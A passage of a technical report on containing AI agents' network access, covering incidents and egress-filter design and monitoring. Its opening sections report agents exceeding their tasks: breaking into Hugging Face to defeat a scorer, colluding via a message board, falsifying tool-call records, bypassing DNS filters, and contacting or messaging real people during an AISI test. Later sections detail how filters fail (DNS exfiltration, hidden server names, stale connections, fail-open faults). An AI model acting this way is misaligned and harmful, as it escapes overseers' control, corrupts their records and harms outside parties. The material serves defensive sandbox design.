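Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI likewise describes them as looking for solutions online. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the expected answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained improperly. Much of their effort went into defeating this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

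METR had better evidence for its conclusion about motive than Hugging Face, which saw only what the agents did. METR read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part because they expected the results to help the other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

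METR's independence had limits. Its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the period under review and could redact information that was not public. METR states that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The scope of its review did not include the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July or checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

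No outsider has tested OpenAI's most reassuring claims. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of its commercial products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims may be true, but they are the company's own estimates of how its safeguards would have performed.

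METR's and OpenAI's reports also conflict over records. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, an agent had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The examples it found were small tests. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither report reconciles them. An investigator who doubts an agent's own record can compare it with network logs kept on a machine the agent cannot reach, much as ROME's developers did with their firewall alerts.

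How much customer data the agents reached is not quite settled. In the wording that skybrian reposted, Hugging Face states that the only customer content involved was a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. In the wording that Schneier quotes, it says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to those solutions.

### 122 runs with the internet switched on

In the same month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, used their internet access against people and organisations that were not part of the test. No filter failed in this incident. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

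AISI tested seven models on cyber security challenges in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, for a total of 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, with the filters that normally prevent cyber misuse turned off. Comparing the two models would also require knowing how many of the 122 runs each had.

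In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through the software supply chain. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. In other runs, agents sent malicious files to real people or planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. Some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have used.

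AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, so discovery probably took far longer than containment. The paper reports that the attempts failed and that, to the institute's knowledge, they did no real-world harm. It leaves open how far the model recognised that its targets were real. In a test full of invented companies and people, an agent might treat a real maintainer as part of the exercise. That would affect how one judges the model, but the maintainer would still have received the same message. If AISI had allowed connections only to the addresses the challenges needed, the network would presumably have blocked most of these actions in either case.

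### Persistent channels and single excursions

In the table, "excursion" means outside contact that ends when the task or run ends and leaves nobody able to send further orders. A persistent channel meets the four conditions set out earlier.

| Case | Who could send orders | What kept the link going | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's reverse tunnel | Whoever ran the outside address, still unidentified | The tunnel itself, while it stayed open | Persistent channel in form; outside control unproven |
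| OpenAI's containers to the internet, July | No outsider known | Repeated requests through the package store | Persistent path without a known outside controller |
| Scripts on Hugging Face's machines | Agents in OpenAI's containers | A request every five seconds | Persistent channel |
| Forged credentials at OpenAI, 19 July | Agents already inside OpenAI's environment | The ability to create new credentials | Lasting access without a standing connection |
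| AISI's 10 runs | No outsider reported | Nothing reported, apart from the accounts left behind | Excursions |
| OpenAI's training run, September | No outsider reported | Nothing reported | Single excursion |

Only the Hugging Face scripts meet all four conditions beyond reasonable doubt, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both documented the scripts receiving commands and returning results. The controllers were AI agents, but to Hugging Face they were outsiders with control of its machines.

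The path out of OpenAI's containers is harder to classify. Agents used it repeatedly and acted on what came back, but the agents themselves issued the commands. A person could have turned it into a control channel at any time by taking over the machine at Modal or posting a convincing message where the agents were looking. Either would have given that person a way to influence hundreds of agents.

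AISI's cases could have changed category in a similar way. An account that one agent leaves on a public service does nothing by itself, but if a later agent finds it and follows the instructions stored there, the account becomes a relay between runs that the operator believes are separate. OpenAI's message board began similarly, with a request for a missing file.

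## How outbound filters work and what each fails to see

An outbound filter can act only on what it can read, and a web request exposes different information at each stage. Suppose an agent in a sandbox fetches the page /forecast from weather.example, at the address 192.0.2.71. The table shows the stages of that request in order.

| Stage | What a filter could read | Filter that acts at this stage |
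|---|---|---|
| The sandbox looks up the site's address | The name weather.example | Control of name lookups |
| The first packet leaves | 192.0.2.71, port 443, TCP | Address and port rules |
| The TLS handshake begins | The name weather.example again, unless the client encrypts it | Server-name matching |
| The agent sends its web request | Only encrypted data, unless a proxy decrypts it | Proxy that checks host, path and method |

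### Address and port rules

The simplest filter checks a packet's destination address, port and protocol against a list. In the weather example, it sees a TCP connection to 192.0.2.71 on port 443 and either passes or drops it. It cannot identify which site the agent is contacting, because a large hosting company may serve thousands of sites from one address. It also cannot see the page the agent requests or the data it sends.

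Lists of addresses also go out of date. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that address rules are insufficient for agents on Kubernetes because operators know outside services by name, and the addresses for those names change. The paper proposes a design and reports no measurements, but this argument doesn't depend on any. If an operator permits 192.0.2.71 today so that an agent can reach a weather site, the site may move by next month and another site may take over the address.

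Address rules are more dependable for destinations that rarely move, such as a company's own copies of public package registries. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One unit of the platform runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. For each task, the training software specifies which domains or registry copies the sandbox may use. It might allow PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, but refuse npm, the JavaScript equivalent. DSec enforces this allowlist by running a small program in the Linux kernel for each sandbox, which checks every packet's address, port and protocol. The platform can change the list while the sandbox runs, so a task can have different access at different stages.

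These rules control where a sandbox connects, but not what it fetches there. DeepSeek's agents looked for ready-made answers by scanning for copies of registries they could reach, fetching GitHub code through Go package proxies, and installing newer releases of software. If a task needs the Go proxy, an address rule has to allow it, so an agent can fetch the answer through the same proxy as the packages. Huang and colleagues present the network rules as a partial remedy and do not measure how much misbehaviour the rules prevent.

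### Control of name lookups

A sandbox normally gets addresses from a resolver, a server that answers DNS lookups. An operator who runs the resolver can configure it to answer for weather.example and refuse every other name. Ordinary software then fails before it sends a packet to a forbidden site. However, a program that already has the site's address can connect without a lookup, so the resolver cannot detect the connection.

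Some filters therefore base their address rules on DNS lookups. When the resolver returns addresses for a permitted name, the filter allows connections to them for a limited time and blocks all others. Podala Narasimha recommends name-aware rules of this kind, which the networking software Cilium provides for Kubernetes. These rules stay current when a service changes address, but they cannot distinguish between two sites that share an address, so allowing one site may give access to both.

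Filtering by domain name is weak unless a rule also restricts IP addresses. In the OpenAI training run of September 2026, the agent bypassed DNS filtering before querying an outside chatbot.

### The server name in the TLS handshake

The client's first TLS message, sent before encryption begins, normally includes the name of the site it wants. A server that hosts many sites needs this name to choose the right certificate. A filter can read the name, compare it with an allowlist and cut the connection before any page data passes. This usually lets the filter distinguish between sites that share an IP address, without needing decryption keys.

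Traffic without TLS has no such field. Vercel's sandboxes filter by domain, and Vercel offers address-range rules as a fallback for older systems that don't use TLS.

The client also chooses the host name that the filter checks, so it can give a false one. Vercel warns that a domain allowlist limits the host name given in the connection's handshake, but not which site on a shared server receives the request. The fix is to decrypt the request and refuse it if the host named inside differs from the one in the handshake.

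Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a newer extension to TLS, can hide the name. A site's operator publishes an encryption key in DNS, and the client sends two versions of its first message. The readable outer version names a front server, which often belongs to a hosting company and serves many sites. The inner version, encrypted with the published key, names the site the client wants, and only the front server can decrypt it. A filter between the client and the front server sees only the front server's name and address.

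When a connection shows the filter only a front server's name and hides the name of the site behind it, the effect depends on the filter's default. A blocklist stops working because the forbidden name never appears in readable form. An allowlist still blocks the connection unless it includes the front server's name, but it may also block a site the operator meant to permit. If the operator fixes this by permitting the front server, every site behind it becomes reachable.

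A better fix is to have the resolver withhold the published keys, so that ordinary clients go back to sending the readable name. The filter should still refuse unlisted outer names, since a program could get a key some other way. An operator can also avoid the problem with a proxy that terminates the TLS connection and reads the host name from the decrypted request.

### A proxy that opens the encryption

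An egress proxy of this kind accepts the sandbox's TLS connection, decrypts and checks the request, and makes a second connection to weather.example. The sandbox's software would normally reject the proxy because it has no trusted certificate for weather.example. The operator therefore creates a certificate authority, which can issue certificates for any site, and configures the sandbox to trust it.

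Whoever holds the authority's private key can impersonate any site to every machine that trusts the authority. Cloudflare (2026) reduces this risk by creating a separate, short-lived authority for each sandbox, so a stolen key would affect only one sandbox. The public certificate goes into the sandbox, while the private key stays in a separate process outside it.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can distinguish reading one page from uploading to another on the same site. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used such a proxy in *Avalon-M1* while training language models to work in teams. Each sandbox had an ordered list of rules that allowed or refused requests by host, path and HTTP method, followed by presets for common package registries and then a rule that refused everything else. The proxy answered a refused request with an error and the reason, so the agent's tool failed immediately instead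 of waiting for a timeout. Before anyone relied on a new policy, a log-only mode showed which requests it would have refused.

Filtering by host name alone was too coarse in training. The agents had to fix bugs in public software projects, and the researchers had removed the later history that contained the official fixes. In one audit after that change, 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The researchers could not always cut off the network, because preparing a task could require GitHub and the package registries.

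The order of the rules also mattered. The public proxy for Go packages can supply any later version of the project being repaired, including the fixed one. Zarov and colleagues therefore blocked the project and its copies by path, and placed those rules before the preset that allowed other Go packages.

Since the proxy handles the decrypted request, it can also add a password or token after checking the request, which keeps the credential out of the sandbox. Cloudflare offers this, and Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes the same feature.

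The proxy can read a request but cannot determine its purpose. A search term may be a customer's name, and an uploaded file may be encrypted. Some software accepts only one particular certificate and does not work through such a proxy, and some uses protocols that the proxy does not support. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes an incident in June in which projects on the default configuration could not start agents in a sandbox because its egress proxy did not support WebSocket, which turns a web request into a lasting two-way connection. This was the safer way for the filter to fail, because it stayed in force.

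No filter on the sandbox's own traffic can detect what a permitted server does next. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the security start-up AIR reported in October 2026 that an approved server's certificate handling could carry data out of a Vercel sandbox to an unapproved server. AIR also reported that Vercel had no patch yet and needed time to find one. Until a patch exists, customers can reduce the risk by keeping secrets out of the sandbox and denying all outbound access when the work does not need it.

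### DNS as an outbound path

An operator can block every connection from a sandbox to the internet and still leave a way out through DNS lookups. The sandbox sends its query to a resolver on the local network. If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it forwards the query to the name server responsible for that domain. Anyone can register a domain and run its name server.

The program in the sandbox chooses the name it looks up and can put data in that name. The domain's owner receives the name and chooses the answer, which can also contain data. The sandbox never exchanges a packet with the outside server because the resolver does so on its behalf, which is a case of transitive reach. If something in the sandbox acts on the answers and keeps making lookups, the arrangement meets all four conditions for a persistent channel.

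A DNS name can have at most 253 characters. A program that used 200 of them for data and made one lookup a second could send 720,000 characters an hour, which is slow for copying a database but enough for passwords, source files and written instructions.

The code interpreter in Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Bedrock AgentCore is a hosted sandbox for running agents' code. AWS has documented that the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode blocks general internet access but still resolves public domain names. In early 2026, AWS described this as intended and directed customers who need complete isolation to VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's own private network, where the customer can control lookups with a DNS firewall.

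The remedy is to resolve only permitted names. The resolver must refuse a forbidden name before it forwards the query, because looking the name up and discarding the answer still lets the data out. The network must also block access to every other resolver, including those that accept lookups over encrypted web connections. Vercel applies its domain policy to DNS as well, and says its strictest setting blocks lookups entirely.

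DNS is easy to overlook in an otherwise strict policy. Podala Narasimha's policy blocks all traffic by default, then permits the cluster's own DNS service, the agent's gateway and a short list of outside names. If that DNS service resolves any public name, a hijacked agent can still send data out through its lookups. A sandbox that does all its outside work through an egress proxy may need no public lookups, because its software can give the proxy a name and the proxy can look up the address after checking the request.

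### Why enforcement belongs outside the sandbox

Many programs read an environment variable, a named setting on the machine, to find out whether to use a proxy and where it is. The variable does not stop a program that ignores it, and an agent with a shell can delete it. In *Arctic-SWE*, a paper on training coding agents at the data company Snowflake, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such a setting "connectivity, not containment". Their sandboxes also have a network rule that blocks direct outbound traffic, so an agent that deletes the variable loses its access to packages without gaining direct outbound access.

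The same reasoning applies to any control that the agent can alter. In the *Avalon-M1* sandboxes, agents had a shell with administrator rights and could rewrite almost any file, including system libraries and the program that ran their commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trusted nothing inside the sandbox and enforced egress rules in the proxy and in a Kubernetes network policy, neither of which the agents could change.

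"Outside" refers more to the agent's permissions than to physical location. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that runs each sandbox as a pod, the Kubernetes unit of one or more containers that share a network address. Before the agent's container starts, a separate container with network privileges installs the filter inside the pod and exits. The agent's container lacks the privilege to change the filter. The only outgoing traffic the filter allows is traffic within the pod and replies to connections opened from outside it. The agent still shares the host's kernel with other pods, so a serious kernel flaw could defeat this protection. Yan and colleagues do not claim that Sandman would withstand a malicious neighbour on the same machine.

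The exception for replies also lets anyone who can run a command in a sandbox receive its output. Earlier versions of Sandman blocked outbound traffic from some pods but did not authenticate incoming requests, and in a live check an unrelated pod ran commands in these supposedly isolated sandboxes. Sandman now requires a separate token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from the training system's pods and the host machine.

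A filter may also start too late to cover everything. GitLab's *security considerations* warns that the setup script for its agents runs outside their sandbox, with access tokens in its environment. Anyone who can edit a project's configuration file can influence what this script does when another user starts an agent. Egress control therefore includes restricting and reviewing changes to that file, even if it contains no network rules.

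### Filters that fail open

A filter fails open when a fault leaves traffic unrestricted. Such a fault is hard to notice because the agent keeps working, often more smoothly than before.

In one live check of Sandman, all six pods labelled "egress-denied" reached the internet. Only a modified version of the software that creates pods installed the filter, and these six came from a version that applied just the label. The fault was narrow, since all 2,540 pods with this label that were already in the same part of the cluster did have the filter. But an audit that relied on labels would have reported the six as isolated. Sandman now applies the label only when it also installs the filter rules.

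Network guards slow down sandbox creation. In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median time was 2.2 seconds without guards and 3.7 seconds with both the inbound and outbound ones, so the outbound filter's share of the extra 1.5 seconds is unknown. Sandman's users created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. An extra 1.5 seconds for each would add up to about 1,300 hours, though spread over thousands of sandboxes running in parallel. In a burst of 10,000 requests, all the sandboxes were ready after 315 seconds with both guards, compared with 237 to 282 seconds in three runs without them. The delay is small for an agent that works for minutes or hours.

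Faults can also come from how software interprets an empty setting. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which GitLab uses for its agents, restricts a program's access to files and the network. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records that the runtime did not properly enforce network restrictions when a policy listed no allowed domains. An administrator would reasonably read an empty allowlist as the strictest policy. Anthropic fixed the fault in version 0.0.16.

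GitLab's runner, the program that carries out an agent's job, could skip the sandbox. It first checks whether the Sandbox Runtime works. If it has too few privileges to create a sandbox, it warns that it is "running command directly without sandbox", according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, and the job proceeds. An administrator who looks only for failed jobs will not see the warning. GitLab now has a setting that prevents this fallback. A runner that handles untrusted material should stop if it cannot create the sandbox.

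The best protection against such faults is to test the network from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. In *Arctic-SWE*, every sandbox tries to connect to three cloud metadata addresses, and the run fails immediately if any of them responds. This test would catch a missing policy on a machine with a metadata service, but not a policy that blocked those addresses and left the rest of the internet open. It also does not test DNS lookups.

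A fuller test would try a public address, look up a name not on the list, and confirm that one permitted destination works. Without the last check, a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass. Sandman's broader probe compares a pod's actual settings, including outbound access, with the declared ones before grading an agent's work. The probe caught every deliberately wrong time limit and random seed on 240 pods, but Yan and colleagues caution that this result does not validate the probe for every setting it reads.

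*Arctic-SWE* also shows why a test should check the result rather than whether a command ran. The researchers removed each project's later history so that agents could not copy the official fix. They let a run continue if a removal step failed, because a slow clean-up would otherwise have ended it. The removal was missing from one earlier run, and nobody noticed until a check for leftover history revealed the problem after 240 training steps. A start-up script that installs firewall rules can also fail without anyone noticing.

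Failing closed also causes problems that can tempt operators to loosen a filter. Liu and colleagues excluded nine of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents, because the problems' own tests need the internet. Yan and colleagues blocked outbound traffic and found that 11 of the 500 official solutions received a different verdict. But leaving the network open inflates pass rates. When Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials with open access and the full project history, the pass rate rose from 50 to 65 per cent. Of the 39 successful runs, 17 had taken the fix from the history and seven had fetched source code from outside.

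### Connections opened under an earlier policy

Many agents need broad network access while they install software and much less afterwards, so the operator tightens the policy after setup. Because a stateful firewall checks its rules only when a connection begins, a connection opened during setup may keep working under the new policy.

A persistent channel could exploit that gap. Suppose a malicious package opens a connection to an outside server during installation and sends a keep-alive every 30 seconds. Ten minutes later, the operator switches to an allowlist that excludes the server. A test that tries to open a new connection to the server will fail, so the operator will conclude that the policy works. But the old connection can still carry commands in and results out for as long as the sandbox runs.

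The *Avalon-M1* proxy closes this gap. The training system requests a policy change and waits for confirmation before it lets the agent run its first command. By the time the confirmation arrives, the proxy has closed every connection that began under the old policy, including those still waiting for an answer from an outside server. This ends any channel that depends on an open connection, such as a tunnel or a long poll. The proxy checks every later request against the new policy, which stops the program from reconnecting or polling unless the new policy permits the destination.

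Before relying on a similar change in another product, such as Vercel Sandbox, an operator should open a connection under the old policy, apply the new one and see whether the connection stays open.

Loosening the policy later requires the same care as tightening it. Some *Avalon-M1* tasks required broader network access for grading, after the agent had finished. A background process the agent left running could wait for the policy to loosen and then connect. Closing old connections does not prevent this, because the process would open a new one that the policy permits. The operator can stop the agent's processes before loosening the policy, or do the grading in a fresh sandbox, as Sandman does by default.

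## Finding a control channel in permitted traffic

A filter allows or blocks each connection based on its destination or, at most, the contents of a single request. Monitoring can compare thousands of connections over hours or days, which helps when the destination is permitted and no single request looks wrong. This was the case in July 2026, when agents ran a command channel through a public Hugging Face dataset.

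### Signals in the traffic

Most of the signals below appear in flow records, the summaries that network equipment keeps of each connection's addresses, ports, times and byte counts. Flow records contain no content, so encryption does not affect them.

| Signal | How a control channel may look | Harmless agent traffic that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Connection length | One connection open for hours | A streaming link to a remote tool server |
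| Regular intervals | A request every few seconds, day and night | Status checks on a long job |
| Bytes sent against bytes received | The machine sends more than it receives | Calls to a model provider |
| Rare destination | A host that no other machine contacts | A page the agent found by searching |
| Refused attempts | Repeated tries at forbidden hosts | A tool's update check that nobody put on the allowlist |

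Flow records can make a long connection look like several short ones. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) used software that started a new record after 30 minutes, so a ten-hour connection would appear as about 20 records. An analyst has to join records with the same addresses and ports before measuring the connection's length.

The byte counts help because a person browsing the web sends short requests and receives long pages. Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Striking Back At Cobalt*, studied Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that attackers also use. A machine controlled through it sends a lot of data when it returns files or command output. Its requests for new orders also stood out because those without results were all the same small size.

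Analysts usually judge rarity across a whole organisation, by how many machines have contacted a host and when the first did. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, store agents' traffic as a matrix of senders and receivers, where a new contact would fill an empty cell. They tested the idea on simulated agents. Rarity does not help detect a control channel relayed through a popular service, since many machines already contact it.

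### A score for regular timing

Security specialists call an infected machine's regular requests for orders "beaconing". A simple way to measure regularity is to list the gaps between one machine's requests to one destination and divide their standard deviation by their mean:

score = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The two series below are invented. Each has six requests in five minutes, so a count of requests would not distinguish them.

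| Series | Gaps in seconds | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 58, 61, 60, 62, 59 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| Irregular | 5, 12, 3, 200, 80 | 60 | 75.6 | 1.26 |

In the regular series, the gaps differ from the mean by −2, 1, 0, 2 and −1. The squares of these differences average 2, so the standard deviation is about 1.4. Dividing that by 60 gives a score of 0.02. In the irregular series, the squares average about 5,716, so the standard deviation is 75.6 and the score is 1.26.

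*Is Your Load Generator Launching Web Requests in Bunches?* (2018), a paper on software that imitates website visitors, uses a score for how requests are spaced in time. Requests that real users make independently score close to 1. A score well below 1 means the requests are too evenly spaced, and a score well above 1 means they come in bunches.

Five gaps are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to support an accusation. Analysts also get better results by calculating the score separately for each hour or so, because otherwise one long gap while a laptop sleeps overnight would outweigh hundreds of regular ones.

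A low score means a program is probably making the requests, but most such programs are harmless. The software company Elastic sells a detection rule for beaconing. Elastic's *Statistical Model Detected C2 Beaconing Activity* warns that monitoring programs such as Metricbeat can set off the rule and advises administrators to add exceptions for them.

### What published detectors achieve

Researchers have looked for regularly timed connections for years. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) compared the intervals between a machine's connections to a regular pattern, then combined the result with other facts about the destination. Recent studies use more data and better statistical methods.

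Detection works best on long recordings. *Botnet Detection Through Periodic Patterns in Command-and-Control Network Traffic* (Oškera, Koumar and colleagues, 2025) used 194 million harmless flows from an internet provider and 160,743 control flows from 32 malware samples run in a laboratory. The researchers divided the traffic into windows of 5 to 60 minutes, kept only the series that were statistically periodic and trained a classifier on those. For most window lengths, more than 99.9 per cent of the classifier's alerts were correct, and it found over 90 per cent of the malicious series. On an older dataset with many short recordings, it often found less than 60 per cent of them.

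That precision may not carry over to an office network. The harmless and malicious flows came from different places, which the researchers warn could bias some timing measurements. The method also treats any traffic without a clear rhythm as harmless.

Parssegny and colleagues used packet counts and sizes instead. They report average F1 scores between 0.78 and 1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with recall (the share of bad traffic found). On recordings of real attacks, the method scored 0.99 after training on a similar Cobalt Strike configuration, but lower on unfamiliar configurations.

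In *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries*, Alageel and Maffeis (2025) argue that regular timing is not enough to find the malware of patient, well-resourced attackers. Their detector also uses name lookups, failed web requests (which were more common in the malicious traffic) and other context. It reached an F1 score of 93 per cent, averaged over the classes of traffic, with false alarms on 0.74 per cent of harmless traffic.

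Nguyen-Huu and colleagues give the strongest reasons for caution. They took 17,577 encrypted flows from 62 recordings of real Cobalt Strike infections, and their best models had F1 scores of 0.856 to 0.878. Labelling every flow malicious would have scored 0.711, because 55.1 per cent of them were malicious. Many of the malicious flows went to the same few servers, and only 4.2 per cent of the distinct pairs of communicating machines and ports were malicious.

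When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1 per cent, a model trained on both flow statistics and TLS handshakes found only 13.2 per cent of the malicious flows. An average of four models found none, although it had the best F1 score. The researchers also showed that one preprocessing mistake, which let information from the test data into training, could raise an F1 score by 0.28. A high score deserves little weight if the paper has not ruled out such mistakes. They recommend using these models to choose traffic for closer review, not to block it.

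### Why agents are harder to judge than office computers

An office computer's traffic mostly follows its user's activity, with pauses when the user reads, goes to lunch or goes home. An agent can work through the night, and much of its ordinary traffic resembles malware contacting its control server. It may check a build every ten seconds, keep a connection to a tool server open all day, or run the same task every hour.

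Calls to a model provider also skew the byte ratio toward outbound traffic. In the agent loop described earlier, the runtime sends the whole, growing message list at each step. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the first request has 10,000 characters, each later request adds 2,000 and each reply has 500. The machine sends 580,000 characters and receives 10,000, a ratio of 58 to 1. On an office computer, that ratio could easily be a sign of data theft. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of real coding-agent workloads, also found long accumulated context and frequent model calls triggered by tools, with pauses at human pace between requests.

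Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 agent runs, including 416 in which agents worked on cyber attack tasks under controlled conditions. The average run produced 89 flows. Harmless runs in which agents operated applications averaged 219 flows, compared with 132 for the attack runs, so an alert for unusually busy agents would have flagged the harmless group.

They then tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on 189 harmless and 20 malicious runs. Every method was more than 90 per cent accurate, but labelling every run harmless would also be more than 90 per cent accurate. Seven of the 13 found fewer than half of the malicious runs. One of the better methods, Deep Fingerprinting, found 17 of the 20 and raised two false alarms. The malicious runs were attack tasks, not agents under an outsider's control, so these figures are better evidence of how hard agent traffic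 is to interpret than of how often a defender would find a control channel.

Evidence on tool servers is thinner. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) sent simulated MCP traffic past a signature scanner and a beacon detector, and neither flagged it. However, the beacon detector also scored simulated malware at zero, because the one-minute runs contained too few connections for it to analyze. Longer recordings of real agents would be a better test. Sohail also proposes that agents identify themselves in the TLS handshake, which would let a network apply separate rules to them.

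### Ten bad sessions among 100,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when bad sessions are rare. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them bad, and its detector flags 95 per cent of bad sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it will flag about 1,000 harmless sessions a day and fewer than 10 bad ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

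Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts are true. If each takes five minutes to check, checking the day's alerts takes 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the alerts to be true.

The next table applies published rates to the same 100,000 sessions. The comparison is rough because one study counted flows and the other counted agent runs.

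| Detector | Bad sessions found, of 10 | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| Deep Fingerprinting, tested by Li and colleagues | 8.5 | 1,060 |
| Combined model of Nguyen-Huu and colleagues | 1.3 | 1,000 |

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) accounts for the analyst's time by measuring how many attacks a detector finds before its false alarms exceed 1, 10 or 100 a day. On real logs from a single source, the detectors it tested found almost no attacks within those limits.

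A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and independent errors, requiring both checks to agree would leave about 9 true alerts and 10 false ones. Two analyses of the same packets are unlikely to be fully independent. In the Cobalt Strike study, the two strongest models nearly always made errors on the same flows, and combining flow statistics with handshake data raised the best F1 score by only 0.022. The second check therefore needs to use something other than traffic patterns, such as the egress policy or the agent's task.

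### Refused attempts under default-deny

A default-deny policy gives analysts evidence that doesn't depend on estimating whether a connection was unusual. On an open network, an agent's request to an attacker's server is one successful connection among 100,000. Under default-deny, the filter blocks the same request and logs the refusal, so the analyst can see that a program tried to reach a destination nobody had approved.

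A refused connection still needs an explanation. The allowlist may lack a host that the task needs, or a tool may be trying to send usage statistics to its maker. These causes tend to produce the same refusals day after day, so an administrator can recognize them and either permit the host or switch off the feature. New refusals are then easier to notice and worth investigating.

Refusals have already helped reveal unwanted connections. ROME's developers learned of its tunnel after a firewall reported policy violations. In the eBay experiment on planted web pages, each request that the allowlist blocked would also have warned a defender. But a channel that uses only permitted destinations produces no refusals, so an empty refusal log does not prove that an agent is behaving as intended.

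A permitted service with one narrow job can be almost as easy to monitor. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes normal traffic at a package proxy as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It recommends alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative function.

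### Linking a connection to a tool call

When an agent connects to an unfamiliar host, the analyst needs to know why. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that a network recording does not identify the program or user behind a connection, so the recording alone cannot explain it. Logs on the machine can identify both. Sysmon, a logging tool for Windows, can record each new process, its connections and the names it looks up. Such logging on a user's machine may not cover agents in containers or virtual machines, and it cannot cover agents that run entirely in the cloud.

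For an agent, the log should also identify the tool call and task behind each connection. A request to weather.example makes sense if the agent has just called its forecast tool for a user who asked about the weather. An analyst should investigate the same request if it occurs during a task about invoices, and should investigate a connection with no tool call behind it even sooner. If a planted instruction caused the connection, the log will show a genuine tool call, but the analyst can use it to find the page the agent read just before.

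The link is harder to make when the connection comes later. *AgentSight* (2025) works from within the operating system to match an agent's encrypted conversation with its model to its actions on the machine. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this fails if a scheduled job acts hours after the agent has exited, because the job is not one of the agent's processes and falls outside the time window AgentSight searches for a match.

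AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label, and the operating system's kernel attaches that label to the resulting processes, files and connections. In one test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. When the script later opened a reverse shell, AgentLoupe traced the connection to the exchange that had produced the script. In another test, it linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had saved in a file.

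The tool slowed three test tasks by between 4.5 and 8 per cent. The design is promising and worked in two demonstrations, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often it misses a link or makes a false one. It also records prompts and replies in readable form, so its logs are sensitive. There is little other research to compare it with. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and put only one in the category for tracing agents' actions and one in the category for egress control.

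Any operator whose agents use an egress proxy can use a simpler version. The runtime can give each session its own identity at the proxy and record the time and arguments of every tool call. The operator should store both the proxy log and the tool call log where the agent cannot change them.

### Responding to an alert

A channel that polls every five seconds can deliver 360 commands in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's delay of about five and a half hours on 19 July 2026 would have allowed nearly 4,000. The speed of a response depends largely on who has the authority to act, and several people may each control only part of the remedy.

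| Action | Who can usually take it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block the destination and close open connections | Network or security team | Other routes and copied credentials |
| Stop the agent and its background processes | The agent's operator | Scheduled tasks and stored instructions |
| Revoke credentials | The owner of each account | Data that has already left |
| Close an account used as a relay | The service provider | Other accounts |

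*C2 Beacon Investigation*, a runbook from the security company OPSWAT, has first-tier analysts assess a beaconing alert and second-tier analysts resolve the cases that the first tier escalates. An analyst who is unfamiliar with the agent may not know whether its task explains the traffic, so the alert should name the agent's operator. The analyst also needs the authority to pause the agent if the operator does not answer.

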